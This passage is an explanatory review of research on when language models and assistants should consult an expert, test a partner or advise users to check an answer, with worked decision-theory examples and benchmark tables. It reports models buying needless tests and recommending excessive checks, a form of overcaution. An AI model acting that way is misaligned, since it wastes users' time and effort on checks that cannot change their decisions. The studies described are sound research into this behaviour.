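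4. Adjust the model to increase qA + (1 − q)z, with penalties for changing its answers.

If z is 0.70 and A is 0.85, the training pushes q up, towards consulting the expert. If a higher cost reduces A to 0.55, the training pushes q down. Because z stays fixed, the model can't improve its training score by becoming more confident.

The researchers compared CAPT with two other methods. One trained directly on the better action, and the other used targets that depended on how much better that action was. Across the three models and three methods, regret on new questions fell by 59% to 87%, from 0.100–0.129 points per question to 0.016–0.041.

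Decisions also became less consistent after training. The researchers tested groups of three offers with the same expected score from consulting, so a model should have made the same choice for all three. The share of groups with mixed choices rose from 0.05–0.10 to 0.11–0.31. These inconsistencies did little harm, because the offers were close to the break-even point and a wrong choice lost only about 0.1 points. Consistency alone also doesn't show that a model decides well, since one that ignored the offer and always answered would have been perfectly consistent.

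Two control runs with Qwen3-4B cast more doubt on the fall in regret. One kept the waiting cost fixed during training, and the other shifted the stated terms so that they no longer matched the training targets. The resulting models hardly ever changed their choice when the offer changed, yet regret still fell by 51% and 56%, compared with 80% for CAPT. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from consulting less overall rather than from using the numbers better.

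Consulting less in general can be harmful when help is worthwhile. When the scoring rules penalized the model's own answers instead of consulting, the two control versions of Qwen3-4B had higher regret than the untrained model. Prompts can have a similar drawback. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) reports that prompts gave only limited control over tool use, and that on hard tasks each avoided call came with a large loss of accuracy.

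### Leaving the choice to a formula

The last experiment compared two ways of choosing between a model's answer and an expert's: letting the model decide whether to ask the expert, and applying the expected-score rule outside the model. Eight models answered 2,000 TriviaQA questions, with Qwen3-32B as the expert. The prompts gave the expert's accuracy as 64%, measured on other questions. Both methods chose between the same stored answers, one from the model and one from the expert. The rule earned 0.180 to 0.273 more points per question than the models' own decisions.

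A simpler version of the rule replaced each model's confidence in an answer with the model's average accuracy on other questions. It gained 0.185 to 0.276 points, so confidence in individual answers added nothing.

The choice of conditions helps explain this. The average covers 18 conditions, with six cost levels for each of three descriptions: an explicit waiting cost, a server delay, and a battery cost for answering without help. In seven of the 18, the same action is better whatever the confidence. For instance, consulting can't be worthwhile at a waiting cost of 0.8, because its expected score is 0.64 − 0.8 = −0.16. Gemma 4 E4B requested help on 90.3% of questions even when a right answer from the expert scored −0.5. By a rough calculation, correcting that one condition accounts for about a quarter of Gemma's average gain. Gemma's corrected confidence was also 0.516 for every question,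 so it added no information.

Elsewhere, signals about individual questions are more useful. In *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) decided when to call a larger model by measuring how much a small model's repeated answers disagreed in meaning. This improved accuracy on GSM8K's school mathematics problems by up to nine percentage points over choosing the same number of questions at random. On a set of artificial arithmetic problems, the same signal was no better than a rule based on how long and complicated the sum looked. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026) found that confidence beat random selection on the multilingual tests Belebele and SIB-200, but in most cases did not reliably do so on MMLU-ProX-Lite.

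A tester should therefore compare any score for individual answers with both average accuracy and the apparent difficulty of the question. Average accuracy is the same for every answer, so it cannot help people decide which answers to check. Separate averages for different kinds of question would work slightly better.

### From buying an answer to recommending a check

The models in the main experiments were small and had reasoning mode switched off, which probably made their choices worse. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) tested six small models on decisions such as whether to offer support to a student who might drop out. The prompt stated how serious each kind of error would be. When the models answered directly, a quarter to a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they gave in the same reply. With step-by-step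 reasoning, this fell to 5–8% for Gemma 4 12B and the two larger Qwen3.5 models, but the three smaller models still contradicted themselves in at least 15% of cases.

The experiment is more useful as a template for testing advice than as a forecast. Current assistants usually have room to reason, so the rates of 20.8% to 94.1% don't predict how often they would recommend a pointless check. A tester could make checking cost more than an error, so that no check is worth making. For example, an hour's work that a user values at $30 isn't worth doing to avoid a possible $10 loss. The opposite test makes the check free and perfect, so that accepting can never be better than checking. Neither test needs an answer key or a confidence estimate. A model that always recommends checking, or always recommends accepting, will fail one of the two tests.

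Given the wording results, a tester could also add a sentence about how long the check takes, keep its total cost the same, and see whether the advice changes.

Real users often won't state both costs, and a good adviser should notice the omission. Yamin and colleagues replaced one or both error costs in some prompts with irrelevant details. When answering directly, the untrained models correctly identified what was missing, or that nothing was, in only 11% to 43% of cases. Fine-tuning raised this to 85% for the smallest Gemma model and at least 93% for the others. For five of the six models, the most accurate system used one fine-tuned model to look for missing costs and another to make the decision when the information was complete. For reliance advice, the first model could prompt the user for the harm an error would do or the effort a check would take before the second recommends anything.

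## Deciding when to test a partner's work

In the expert experiment, each question was independent, so an expert's answer had no effect on later choices. But a check can also be worth making because it informs later choices. For example, someone who checks a chatbot's first ten figures learns something about how far to trust the next hundred.

Chu and Huang built their October 2026 benchmark around decisions of this kind. In each of its 324 scenarios, a model makes three decisions in a row about an imperfect partner, and the prompt states every probability and cost.

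### Expected cost-to-go

In one scenario, a model has a small job of type X, then a job of type Y, then a final job of type X. It can delegate each job to a partner for free, but loses 4, 8 or 12 if the partner fails. Or it can pay 1.8, 2.6 or 3.5 for a backup that always succeeds but reveals nothing about the partner. For each type of job, there is a 70% chance that the partner is good at it. A good partner succeeds 90% of the time, and any other succeeds 30% of the time. After the first job, a software change may alter how good the partner is at X.

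The calculation starts with the last job and works backwards. What the model should do there depends on what it learned from the first job:

| First job | Partner's chance of success on the final job | Expected loss from delegating it | Best choice and its cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner succeeded | 0.735 | 3.18 | delegate, 3.18 |
| Partner failed | 0.510 | 5.88 | backup, 3.50 |
| Model used the backup | 0.672 | 3.94 | backup, 3.50 |

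The partner succeeds at the first job 72% of the time. If the model delegates that job, the final one costs 0.72 × 3.18 + 0.28 × 3.50 = 3.27 on average, which is 0.23 less than if the model had learned nothing. The first job also has a lower expected cost when delegated (1.12, against 1.80 with the backup). Over all three jobs, the expected total is 6.63 if the model starts by delegating and 7.54 if it starts with the backup.

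These totals are examples of expected cost-to-go, which is the expected cost of an action now plus the expected cost of everything after it, assuming that all later choices are the best ones. Let h be the history so far, a the action, cₜ the cost at step t, and o the feedback that follows. Then

Qₜ(h, a) = E[cₜ | h, a] + Σₒ P(o | h, a) Vₜ₊₁(h, a, o)

Vₜ(h) = the lowest Qₜ(h, a) over all available actions.

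Qₜ(h, a) is the cost-to-go of action a, and Vₜ(h) is the cost-to-go of the best action. V₄ is zero because nothing follows the third decision. The regret of action a is Qₜ(h, a) − Vₜ(h).

### Checks that cannot change the decision

Suppose the backup for the final job cost 3.00 instead of 3.50. It would then be the best choice whether the partner had succeeded or failed at the first job. Seeing the first result would still change the partner's estimated chance of success, to 0.735 after a success or 0.510 after a failure, but the final job would cost 3.00 either way, so the information would be worth nothing.

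*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* gives a short proof that a check can reduce the expected loss only by changing what the person does. If the person will take the same action whatever the check finds, good news lowers the expected loss and bad news raises it, but these changes cancel out on average. In the example, always delegating the final job has an average loss of 0.72 × 3.18 + 0.28 × 5.88 = 3.94, the same as with no information.

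Doctors face the same problem when deciding whether to test a patient for malaria. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* argues that a test makes sense only if its result could change the treatment decision. The doctor should neither test nor treat when the probability of malaria is below a lower threshold, treat without testing when it is above an upper threshold, and test only when it falls between the two.

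The one-step rule for accepting or checking an answer is based on the assumption that catching an error always prevents a loss, but some errors don't affect the decision. Suppose a taxpayer can deduct either a fixed $15,000 or the total of certain expenses, and a chatbot puts that total at $9,000. If that total could plausibly be off by $2,000 but not by $6,000, the taxpayer should take the fixed deduction without checking, even if the total is very likely to be wrong.

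The value of a check also depends on which choices are still open. Howard (1973) made this point about information in general in *The Theory and Application of Decision Analysis*, and warned that the usual calculations of the value of information need great care when a person can gather it in stages.

Two checks can be worthless separately but valuable together, so a person who judges them one at a time may wrongly skip both. Suppose a report is usable only if both of its figures are right, and each is right with probability 0.5, independently of the other. Using a faulty report costs 10, and replacing it costs 3. Without any checks, using the report costs 7.50 on average, so the person should replace it. Checking only one figure has no value, because even if that figure is right, using the report still costs 5 on average and the person should still replace it. But if the person checks both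 figures, there is a 25% chance that both are right, which saves 3, so the pair is worth 0.75. If each check costs 0.40, the expected cost of checking is 0.60, because the person needs the second check only if the first figure is right. The pair is therefore worth more than it costs.

The software in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* looks two checks ahead when no single check seems worthwhile. In simulated tool-use tasks, it spent 34% less on checks than a fixed policy with the same information, and both had a harmful-approval rate of 0%. However, it was very cautious and let the agent proceed with only 44% of proposed actions.

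### Tests that weren't worth their price

In 74 of Chu and Huang's scenarios, the model works with two contributors and can pay to test one of them before the work starts. One of the two may later be replaced. Testing is the best first action in 42 of these scenarios, and skipping the test is best in the other 32.

One of the 32 involves an archive team that can test a junior source of counterexamples for 0.30. Without the test, the expected cost-to-go is 10.009. The test reduces the expected later loss by only 0.046, so buying it raises the total to about 10.262. GPT-5.6 Sol skipped the test, and the other six models bought it. Gemini 3.8 Flash then saw a successful result and made the best choices for the rest of the scenario, so its outcome alone wouldn't show that buying the test was a mistake.

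The table shows how often each model made the best choice at all three stages of a scenario and how it handled the decision to test.

| Model | All three choices best (324 scenarios) | Needless tests (32 scenarios) | Needless tests with no value at all | Useful tests skipped (42 scenarios) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81.5% | 26 | 15 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 77.8% | 5 | 2 | 2 |
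| GPT-6 Luna | 74.7% | 13 | 6 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 62.3% | 29 | 18 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.3% | 21 | 12 | 8 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 56.5% | 14 | 8 | 5 |

Overall, the seven models bought a needless test 48% of the time they had the chance, but skipped only 7% of the useful ones. In another 20 cases where a test was worthwhile, they made a different mistake, such as testing the wrong contributor.

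A model that always tested would never skip a useful test, so skipping few of them doesn't by itself show good judgement. Sonnet bought a test in 91% of the scenarios where none was worthwhile, and bought the right test in 90% of those where one was. Its decision to test therefore hardly depended on whether testing was worthwhile. Haiku often made both mistakes, buying 21 needless tests and missing 8 useful ones.

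Of the 108 needless tests, 61 would have had no value even if they had been free, because no result could have led to a better choice later. All but one of the 108 were tests of the contributor who was certain to stay. The models seem to have taken into account that information about someone who might be replaced would soon be out of date, but not whether information about the other contributor was worth the fee.

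The overall scores for DeepSeek and Qwen partly reflect formatting problems. If the scoring program couldn't read a reply, the scenario ended and counted as a failure. This must have happened in at least 41 scenarios for DeepSeek and 49 for Qwen, based on the number of decisions they never reached. DeepSeek made the best choice at every decision in at least 89% of the scenarios it completed, a higher rate than Gemini's.

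### Learning without a test

People can also learn about a partner from ordinary work. In 15 of the scenarios, the best first action has a slightly higher immediate cost but provides information that reduces later costs by more. In one, the model needs a delivery route and has two advisers. Reserving both advisers' routes has an expected immediate cost of 1.837, compared with 1.860 for relying on one adviser. But reserving both shows only whether at least one route worked. Relying on one adviser shows whether that adviser's route was good, which reduces the expected total cost over all three stages from 9.282 to 8.681.

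Sonnet chose the immediate saving in 14 of the 15 scenarios, and Haiku did so in all of them. Sol always made the better long-term choice. Seven of the 15 had a matching scenario in which the same kind of information came from a paid audit rather than from the work itself. Sonnet bought the audit in all seven matching scenarios, although it had chosen wrongly in all seven originals. It was evidently willing to pay for information that the prompt labelled as a check, but overlooked information that came with another action. Counting how often a model recommends a check would therefore be a poor measure of whether it understands what information is worth.

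### The right direction, but too much protection

Chu and Huang also wrote 36 pairs of histories that differ in what the model has seen of the partner. The best action differs between the two histories in 31 pairs and is the same in the other five. One of those five uses the three jobs described above. The partner's success or failure at the Y job is not evidence of its ability at X, so the model should delegate the final job in both histories.

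Gemini, Sonnet and DeepSeek correctly changed or kept their action in all 36 pairs. But Gemini chose the best action in both histories in only 35 pairs, Sonnet in 31 and DeepSeek in 34. In a pair about contracts, the model has used a default contract for one job and must choose terms for the next two. A performance contract costs more but may lead to better work, and a guaranteed contract offers even more protection.

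| Result of the first job | Best contract | Choice of Gemini and Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the quality check | default | performance |
| Failed the quality check | performance | guaranteed |

Both models rightly became more cautious after a failure, but they paid for too much protection in each case. Every model except Sol adjusted in the right direction on this pair but failed to choose the best contract at least once.

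### Exact probabilities

A model might buy a needless test because it has misjudged the partner's reliability. Chu and Huang reran 24 scenarios with exact probabilities, which helps to check this explanation. In the three-job scenario, for example, the prompt gave the probabilities that the partner was good at both X and Y, only one, or neither.

The comparison covers only the 396 decisions where the earlier history was the same and both replies were usable. Adding the probabilities corrected 18 errors and introduced 10. Haiku corrected six of its eight errors but made five new ones, GPT-6 Luna corrected four of its six but made three new ones, and Sol made one new error. Qwen made three correct decisions in 20 scenarios, up from 12, but only two of its usable decisions improved, so most of that gain probably came from the program being able to read more of its replies.

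Chu and Huang ran each scenario only once per condition, so some of these changes may be random variation between runs. The small net gain still makes sense, because the model has to turn the probabilities into a chance of success, multiply the chance of failure by the loss, and compare the result with the fee. Chu and Huang suggest that future work test prompts that connect each action directly to its expected cost.

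### Too much and too little checking elsewhere

*Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) measured whether models stop checking a partner who proves reliable. Three copies of a model and one scripted player had to assemble a four-part password, and each player knew only one part. Checking another player's part cost a coin. A wrong password eliminated the player who submitted it, but if nobody submitted a password, the game eliminated a random player.

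When the scripted player was always right, four of the six models checked 60% to 85% less per game than they did without memory of earlier games. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, went from 4.9 checks to 1.3. Gemini 2.5 Flash barely changed, from 6.2 to 5.7. It had the lowest score in every scenario, and when the scripted player sometimes failed, 99% of Gemini's deaths came from nobody submitting a password. That result depends on delay being deadly in this game. Chen didn't calculate the best number of checks, so the experiment shows which models respond to a good record but not which check the right amount.

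Karim and Keon (2026), in *Explore or Confirm?*, found that some models retest too much and others too little. In their simulated laboratory, a model had 60 slightly noisy measurements with which to find the best protein variant. Measuring a variant again gave a better estimate of its quality but left one fewer measurement for new variants. On a computer-generated set of variants, simple scripted strategies used 24% to 38% of their measurements on repeats. GPT-6.1 Sol used 44%, Opus 4.7 75%, DeepSeek V3.1 91% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 94%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro used 14% and often picked a winner it had measured only once. All five models ended with a worse variant than the simplest scripted strategy did.

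Even when the readings were exact, the three models that repeated too much spent half to nearly all of their measurements on repeats. They needed some repeats because about 15% of orders failed and returned nothing, but far fewer than they made. Giving them a running summary of past readings changed the share of repeats by at most five percentage points. Giving them a list of untried variants reduced it in all three models, which suggests that they repeated tests partly because they had run out of new variants to try. Excessive checking can therefore have causes other than misjudging what a check is worth.

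### The price of advising a check

Chu and Huang didn't test how models advise people, but if their models gave advice the way they made their own choices, they could waste a lot of people's time. At ten minutes per check, the 18 tests with no value that Sonnet chose would take a person three hours, and no result could justify that time.

When a user hasn't stated the costs, it is often reasonable to lean towards checking. That reason didn't apply to models in the benchmark, because the prompt gave every cost. Sol's result shows that at least one model can do the whole calculation when the costs are given, including the effect on later decisions.

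Real users rarely provide this much information. Besides leaving out the costs, they may not say what they would do if the figure were wrong, but a model can ask. If the user would do the same thing either way, the model can recommend accepting the figure without knowing the other numbers.

Advice should also take into account what else depends on the answer. Suppose a chatbot has converted 20 figures by the same method, and there is a 10% chance that the method is wrong and so all 20 figures are wrong. Each wrong figure means a loss of 5, and a perfect check of one figure means a loss of 2. Taken alone, a figure has an expected loss of 0.50, so under the one-step rule the user should accept it. But checking a single figure shows whether the method works for all 20, which prevents an expected loss of 10. The best advice is to check one figure and, if it is right, accept the other 19.

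## Computing the advice from a confidence score

Most of the models in Chu and Huang's benchmark bought needless tests even though the prompt gave every cost and probability. A short program can do the calculation instead. It compares an estimate of the chance that the answer is right with the break-even confidence, then recommends accepting the answer if the estimate is higher or checking it if the estimate is lower. You et al. found that a rule of this kind earned more points than the models' own decisions, but it can give wrong advice if the estimate is inaccurate.

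### Repairing the score

The usual way to correct a model's confidence is to collect answers known to be right or wrong and adjust the scores to match. This can fail when the labelled answers come from one kind of question and users ask another. Dey and colleagues developed a method for that situation:

1. Train a second model, called a probe, on the labelled answers. It predicts whether an answer is right from more information than the confidence score contains.
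2. Run the probe on unlabelled answers to the new kind of question.
3. Fit a curve that replaces each confidence score with the probe's average prediction for answers with similar scores. The curve never falls as the score rises, so answers keep their order, apart from ties.

The probe's errors on individual answers don't distort the curve if they cancel out among answers with the same score. If the probe's estimates are 0.08 too high for every answer, the repaired scores will also be 0.08 too high, and adding more unlabelled answers won't reduce that error.

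Dey and colleagues tested the method on two small models and three changes in the type of question, such as from general knowledge and history to science. The average squared gap between the score and the outcome was 4.9% to 16.4% lower than when they corrected the scores using only the old labels. Using the probe's predictions directly worked better still in all six tests.

### Decisions at three review costs

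Dey and colleagues use Chow's threshold to turn scores into decisions. They assign a loss of 1 to accepting a wrong answer and a loss of c to a review, and they assume that a review never fails. The rule is to accept an answer when its score is at least 1 − c. If c is 0.10, accepting a wrong answer is ten times as bad as a review.

In one experiment, Qwen2.5-3B answered 598 competition mathematics problems. The same model, used as the probe, judged in a second pass whether each answer was true or false. The researchers calibrated these judgements on 500 easier problems with known answers. The table gives the average loss per answer, with the share of answers accepted in brackets.

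| Policy | c = 0.10 | c = 0.25 | c = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule with original confidence | 0.147 (58%) | 0.260 (98%) | 0.268 (100%) |
| Rule with repaired confidence | 0.104 (1%) | 0.245 (95%) | 0.267 (99.8%) |
| Rule with the second pass itself | 0.115 (55%) | 0.191 (85%) | 0.233 (90%) |
| Review everything | 0.100 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| Accept everything | 0.268 | 0.268 | 0.268 |

At a review cost of c = 0.10, none of the scores beats reviewing everything. The repaired score comes close only because it sends 99% of the answers to review. At the two higher review costs, the repaired score barely improves on the better of the two trivial policies, while the second pass clearly reduces the loss. In a separate timing test, the second pass took about 0.04 seconds per answer, compared with 11 seconds to produce the answer and its original confidence. In this case, running the second pass on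 every answer would be better than using it only to repair the score.

A fixed threshold can also turn a tiny change in the scores into a large change in the advice. In another mathematics test, refitting the curve lowered Qwen's highest score from 0.900015 to 0.899516. With c = 0.10, the threshold is 0.9, so the share of answers accepted fell from 73% to zero. If the scores had been accurate, the change in advice would hardly have mattered, since regret is small near the threshold. But the probe overestimated the accuracy of the highest-scoring answers by about five percentage points, so accepting them was probably a mistake, and it was only by chance that refitting the curve prevented it.

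### Fitting the threshold to labelled answers

Someone with labelled answers can leave the original score unrepaired, try different thresholds on it, and keep the threshold with the lowest loss. Dey and colleagues compared the two approaches at six review costs from 0.05 to 0.50, for two models and two sets of questions. When both approaches used the same labels, the repaired score had the lower average loss in 14 of the 24 comparisons and the fitted threshold did in the other 10, but every difference was below 0.001.

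Both approaches then received additional labels, and the threshold for the repaired score was also fitted. This time, the threshold on the original score had the lower loss in 23 of 24 comparisons. The original scores in these tests had already been corrected once, which left little to repair.

A fitted threshold suits only one ratio of the effort of checking to the harm from an error. A service can use the same labelled answers to fit a threshold for each ratio, but it needs enough answers with very high scores to set the strictest thresholds reliably. A calibrated score works for every ratio without refitting.

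### Finding errors that the score misses

A developer can audit the score because it is separate from the advice. Dey and colleagues looked for groups of answers in which confidence was too high on average. One group of 510 answers from Qwen had an average confidence of 0.92, but only 1.2% were right.

Nearly all of these answers were about 1,024 tokens long, the maximum allowed. The researchers inspected 20 of them and found that all had been cut off before giving a final answer. A rule that flags answers of exactly 1,024 tokens picks out almost the same group. Finding and confirming the problem took more than 1,100 labelled answers, but any service that uses the score can now apply the rule without any labels.

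### Choosing which answers to check

The threshold rule treats each answer separately, so it can recommend more checks than a person has time for. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, propose ranking answers by

review value = r × k × h / c,

where r is the chance that the answer is wrong, k is how readily a reviewer could correct the error, h is the harm it would do, and c is the checking cost. This is close to the value of a check divided by its cost, with k in place of the share of errors caught. The researchers calculate k by multiplying two ratings: how clearly the evidence shows what is wrong, and how close it comes to dictating a single correction.

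Suppose a person has time to check one of two answers. An error in either costs 10, and the checks take equally long.

| Answer | Chance it is wrong | Share of errors the person could correct | Expected loss prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 25% | 0.4 × 0.25 × 10 = 1 |
| B | 25% | 80% | 0.25 × 0.8 × 10 = 2 |

A is more likely to be wrong, but checking B prevents twice as much loss.

If some checks take longer than others, choosing the ones with the highest value per minute doesn't always produce the best selection. With ten minutes available, a six-minute check worth 9 has a higher value per minute than either of two five-minute checks worth 7 each. But it leaves too little time for either of them, and together they are worth 14.

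Park and colleagues tested the formula on 720 answers about financial reports and scientific claims. Half were right, and half contained planted errors of five kinds, from altered numbers to overstated claims. They set k and h by hand for each kind of error and assumed every check took the same effort. They counted an error as corrected only if the reviewer saw the answer and a fixed rule could repair the error from the evidence.

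When there was time to check only 20% of the answers (144), ranking them by risk found about 142 wrong answers, and ranking them by review value found 144. But only about 43 of the errors found by the risk ranking were correctable, compared with 102 for the review value ranking. A crude ranking by surface features found only about half as many wrong answers as the risk ranking, but still led to about 67 corrections.

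| Share of answers checked | Errors left uncorrected, ranked by risk | Errors left uncorrected, ranked by review value | Lowest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 98.9% | 90.3% | 90.0% |
| 10% | 96.2% | 82.8% | 80.0% |
| 20% | 88.1% | 71.6% | 60.0% |
| 40% | 70.4% | 55.6% | 55.6% |

Part of this advantage comes from the benchmark's design. The repair rules can correct all altered numbers, which have the highest k, but no overstated claims, which have the lowest, so the ranking favours the same kinds of error as the scoring does. When Park and colleagues raised both of the ratings that k is based on by 0.2, the advantage disappeared (88.8% of errors left uncorrected, against 88.1% for ranking by risk). Ranking by review value also left more of the serious errors unchecked. At the 20% budget, it missed 67% of wrong answers, weighted by harm, compared with 55% for ranking by risk.

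Another problem for reliance advice is that the scoring gives no credit for finding an error that nobody can correct, even though the person who finds it can still discard the answer. Suppose that in the two-answer example, discarding an answer loses 5 and using a wrong one loses 10. Checking A is then worth 0.4 × (0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 5) = 2.50 and checking B is worth 0.25 × (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5) = 2.25, so the person should now check A.

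### When discarding beats checking

The option to discard an answer also explains why an imperfect check can become more worthwhile as the stakes grow, then stop being worthwhile as they grow further. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* proves this for an agent's stored information, but the proof uses only the chance of an error, the losses and the reliability of the check, so it also applies to an answer that a person has.

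Let D be the loss from discarding the answer, for example the work of finding another one. Let u be the share of such answers that fail the check, and s the share that are wrong but pass. The three options have these expected losses:

- **Accept:** (1 − p)L
- **Discard:** D
- **Check, and discard the answer if it fails:** c + uD + sL

Suppose an answer is right with probability 0.9, discarding it loses 10, and checking it loses 1. The check gives the correct verdict on 90% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones. It then fails 18% of all answers, and 1% of all answers are wrong but pass.

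| Error cost L | Accept | Discard | Check first | Best advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 10 | 3.0 | accept |
| 50 | 5 | 10 | 3.3 | check |
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 3.8 | check |
| 500 | 50 | 10 | 7.8 | check |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 12.8 | discard |

The advice changes from accept to check at about L = 31 and from check to discard at L = 720. A check is most useful at L = 100, because accepting and discarding are equally good there. At L = 1,000, the 1% of answers that are wrong but pass the check already account for a loss of 10, as much as discarding the answer without checking it.

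No wrong answer passes a perfect check, so checking beats discarding at any level of harm, provided that c is less than pD (9 in the example). If c is higher, checking is never the best choice.

"Check this first" can be bad advice when the stakes are high and the only available check is weak. For example, someone who has asked a chatbot for a drug dose, and could confirm it only with a similar chatbot, should ignore the answer and ask a pharmacist.

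### Learning when a cheap check is enough

A service can also combine a cheap automatic check with an expensive, reliable one, such as inspection by a person. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that scores every answer with the cheap check, then accepts the answer, rejects it or sends it for the expensive check.

If the score w is calibrated, accepting an answer has an expected loss of (1 − w)L and rejecting it has an expected loss of wR, where L is the loss from accepting a wrong answer and R is the loss from rejecting a right one. If checking an answer has a loss of c, the best policy is to accept answers with scores above 1 − c/L, reject those below c/R, and check the rest. With c = 1, L = 10 and R = 4, this means accepting above 0.90 and rejecting below 0.25.

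Easily computed scores are often badly calibrated, so Kiyani and colleagues' algorithm learns the two thresholds as it goes. The operator sets limits on the share of wrong answers that the system accepts unchecked and the share of right answers that it rejects unchecked. Suppose both limits are 15%. When the more demanding check finds a wrong answer, the algorithm raises the acceptance threshold by 0.85 of a step if the answer scored above it, or lowers it by 0.15 of a step if the answer scored below it. These movements balance when 15% of wrong answers score above the threshold. The algorithm adjusts the rejection threshold in the same way when the check finds a right answer.

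The algorithm also sends a small random share of the answers it would have accepted or rejected to be checked, and gives those results more weight to make up for their rarity. Without these random checks, a system that accepted almost everything would have no data on which accepted answers were wrong.

Kiyani and colleagues tested the algorithm on small Sudoku puzzles, where a language model proposed one digit at a time.

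| Policy | Puzzles solved | Expensive checks per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Expensive check every time | 44.2% | 5.32 |
| Algorithm, 1% targets | 43.1% | 2.87 |
| Algorithm, 5% targets | 42.1% | 2.06 |
| Algorithm, 20% targets | 36.2% | 0.76 |
| Cheap check only | 33.6% | 0 |

With 1% targets, the algorithm made 46% fewer expensive checks and solved almost as many puzzles. The reduction was smaller on the hardest mathematics problems, where the confidence score was less decisive. There the algorithm reached 60% accuracy with 2 expensive checks per problem, compared with 63.5% accuracy with 2.8 checks when it used the expensive check every time.

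### What the error guarantees cover

Kiyani and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the share of wrong answers accepted unchecked is at most the target plus a margin. The result holds for any sequence of questions, any language model and any cheap score. After N wrong answers, the margin is

(1 + 2η/q)/(ηN) + √(2 ln(4/δ)/(Nq)) + ln(4/δ)/(3Nq),

where q is the smallest probability of a random expensive check and η is the step size. The same formula covers right answers rejected unchecked, with N counting right answers.

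This margin can be large. With q = 0.1, η = 0.05 and 95% certainty, it is about 0.35 after 1,000 wrong answers and 0.10 after 10,000. For a target of 15%, the system is therefore guaranteed to accept at most 50% of the first 1,000 wrong answers, or 25% of the first 10,000. In Kiyani and colleagues' experiments, however, the error rates settled close to the 15% target.

*Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* reported much worse results after running the same algorithm with a 20% target on four sets of 200 to 600 problems. The algorithm accepted between 26% and 84% of wrong answers, depending on the problems and the cheap checker. The theorem allows a wide margin for such short runs, so these results don't contradict it.

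The paper's own method chooses between two cheap checkers for each answer and considers how many of the other candidate answers to the same problem agree with that answer. It kept both error rates below 20% on all four sets, with higher accuracy and a lower total cost than either checker alone. On competition mathematics, for example, accuracy rose from 69.8% with the better single checker to 73.3%, and the cost per answer fell from 0.34 to 0.31 expensive checks. Because the results combine both changes, they don't show how much of the gain came from choosing between checkers.

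This method has a similar error guarantee and a second guarantee for its choice of checker. Over time, its average loss approaches that of the best single checker. The loss includes how far the checker's score is from the truth and the cost of running the checker, but not the cost of expensive checks, so the guarantee doesn't limit the total cost.

The error guarantees limit the share of wrong answers that the system accepts, which is easy to confuse with the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The two can be very different. Suppose 900 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and the system accepts 15% of the wrong ones and 85% of the right ones without further checking. It meets both 15% targets, but it accepts 135 wrong answers and only 85 right ones, so 61% of the accepted answers are wrong.

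Targets for the share of wrong answers accepted are also averages over all questions. A service could meet a 15% target by accepting 5% of wrong answers about tax deadlines and 55% of those about deductions, if four-fifths of its wrong answers were about deadlines. Someone who asks about a deduction would then have much less protection than the overall figure suggests.

The guarantees assume the expensive check is correct. On two of the four problem sets, that check was GPT-4o's judgement, so the error rates there measure disagreement with GPT-4o.

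### Rule or recommendation

A rule always gives the same advice for the same inputs. If the advice is bad, a developer can find out whether the confidence, the costs or the threshold caused it. A rule is therefore the better choice for large numbers of similar answers, such as figures taken from invoices, where an organisation can estimate the costs once and check a sample of answers to get labels.

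An ordinary conversation rarely provides the costs or the labels. Even deciding whether a repaired score is better than the original takes a fair amount of labelled data. In tests that replayed past results, Dey and colleagues' most efficient procedure adopted a better score 67% of the time with 250 labelled questions and 79% of the time with 500.

The online methods would need users to report what their checks found. They would also have to randomly ask some users to check answers that the system rates as safe. These checks would usually waste those users' time, but would improve the advice for everyone else.

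A model that makes its own recommendation needs none of this data, and it can pick up clues about the stakes from the conversation. But the experiments on abstaining and buying help give little reason to trust it to weigh those stakes correctly.

A system can combine the two approaches. The model could work out the costs from the conversation, or ask for them, and a program could do the comparison. The assistant could then show the user the costs it assumed so that the user could correct them. Rough estimates are often enough. In the earlier tax example, the figure has a 0.95 chance of being right, and a reliable check takes $30 worth of the user's time. The check is worthwhile if an error would cost more than $600, so the assistant needs to ask only whether it would.

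## What assistants say about checking in ordinary conversations

When no program computes the advice and the user doesn't ask for it, the user gets a warning only if the assistant volunteers one. Developers write guidance for their models to try to influence this.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's guidance on how its models should behave, says an assistant should be "forthright with the user about its knowledge, confidence, capabilities, and actions", especially about anything that would surprise the user or have serious consequences. The assistant should also explain possible side effects of its advice and not deliberately withhold information that would significantly change the user's understanding. Developers and users can override these defaults with explicit instructions.

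This wording dates from October 2025. It covers uncertainty and touches on stakes, but doesn't specify when an assistant should recommend a check. An assistant can follow it by stating its confidence and letting the user decide whether to check. OpenAI updated the document in August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the update clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

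OpenAI's guidance describes how it wants its models to behave, which can differ from how they do behave. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) calls the guidance a "north star" and introduces tests of how well models follow it. Product changes can also affect how often users see a warning. In March 2026, OpenAI announced that an update to GPT-5.3 Instant would reduce unnecessary caveats. Users lose little if the update removes a caveat that appeared on every answer, but they could lose a lot if it also removes warnings about particular errors.

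### Half a million replies

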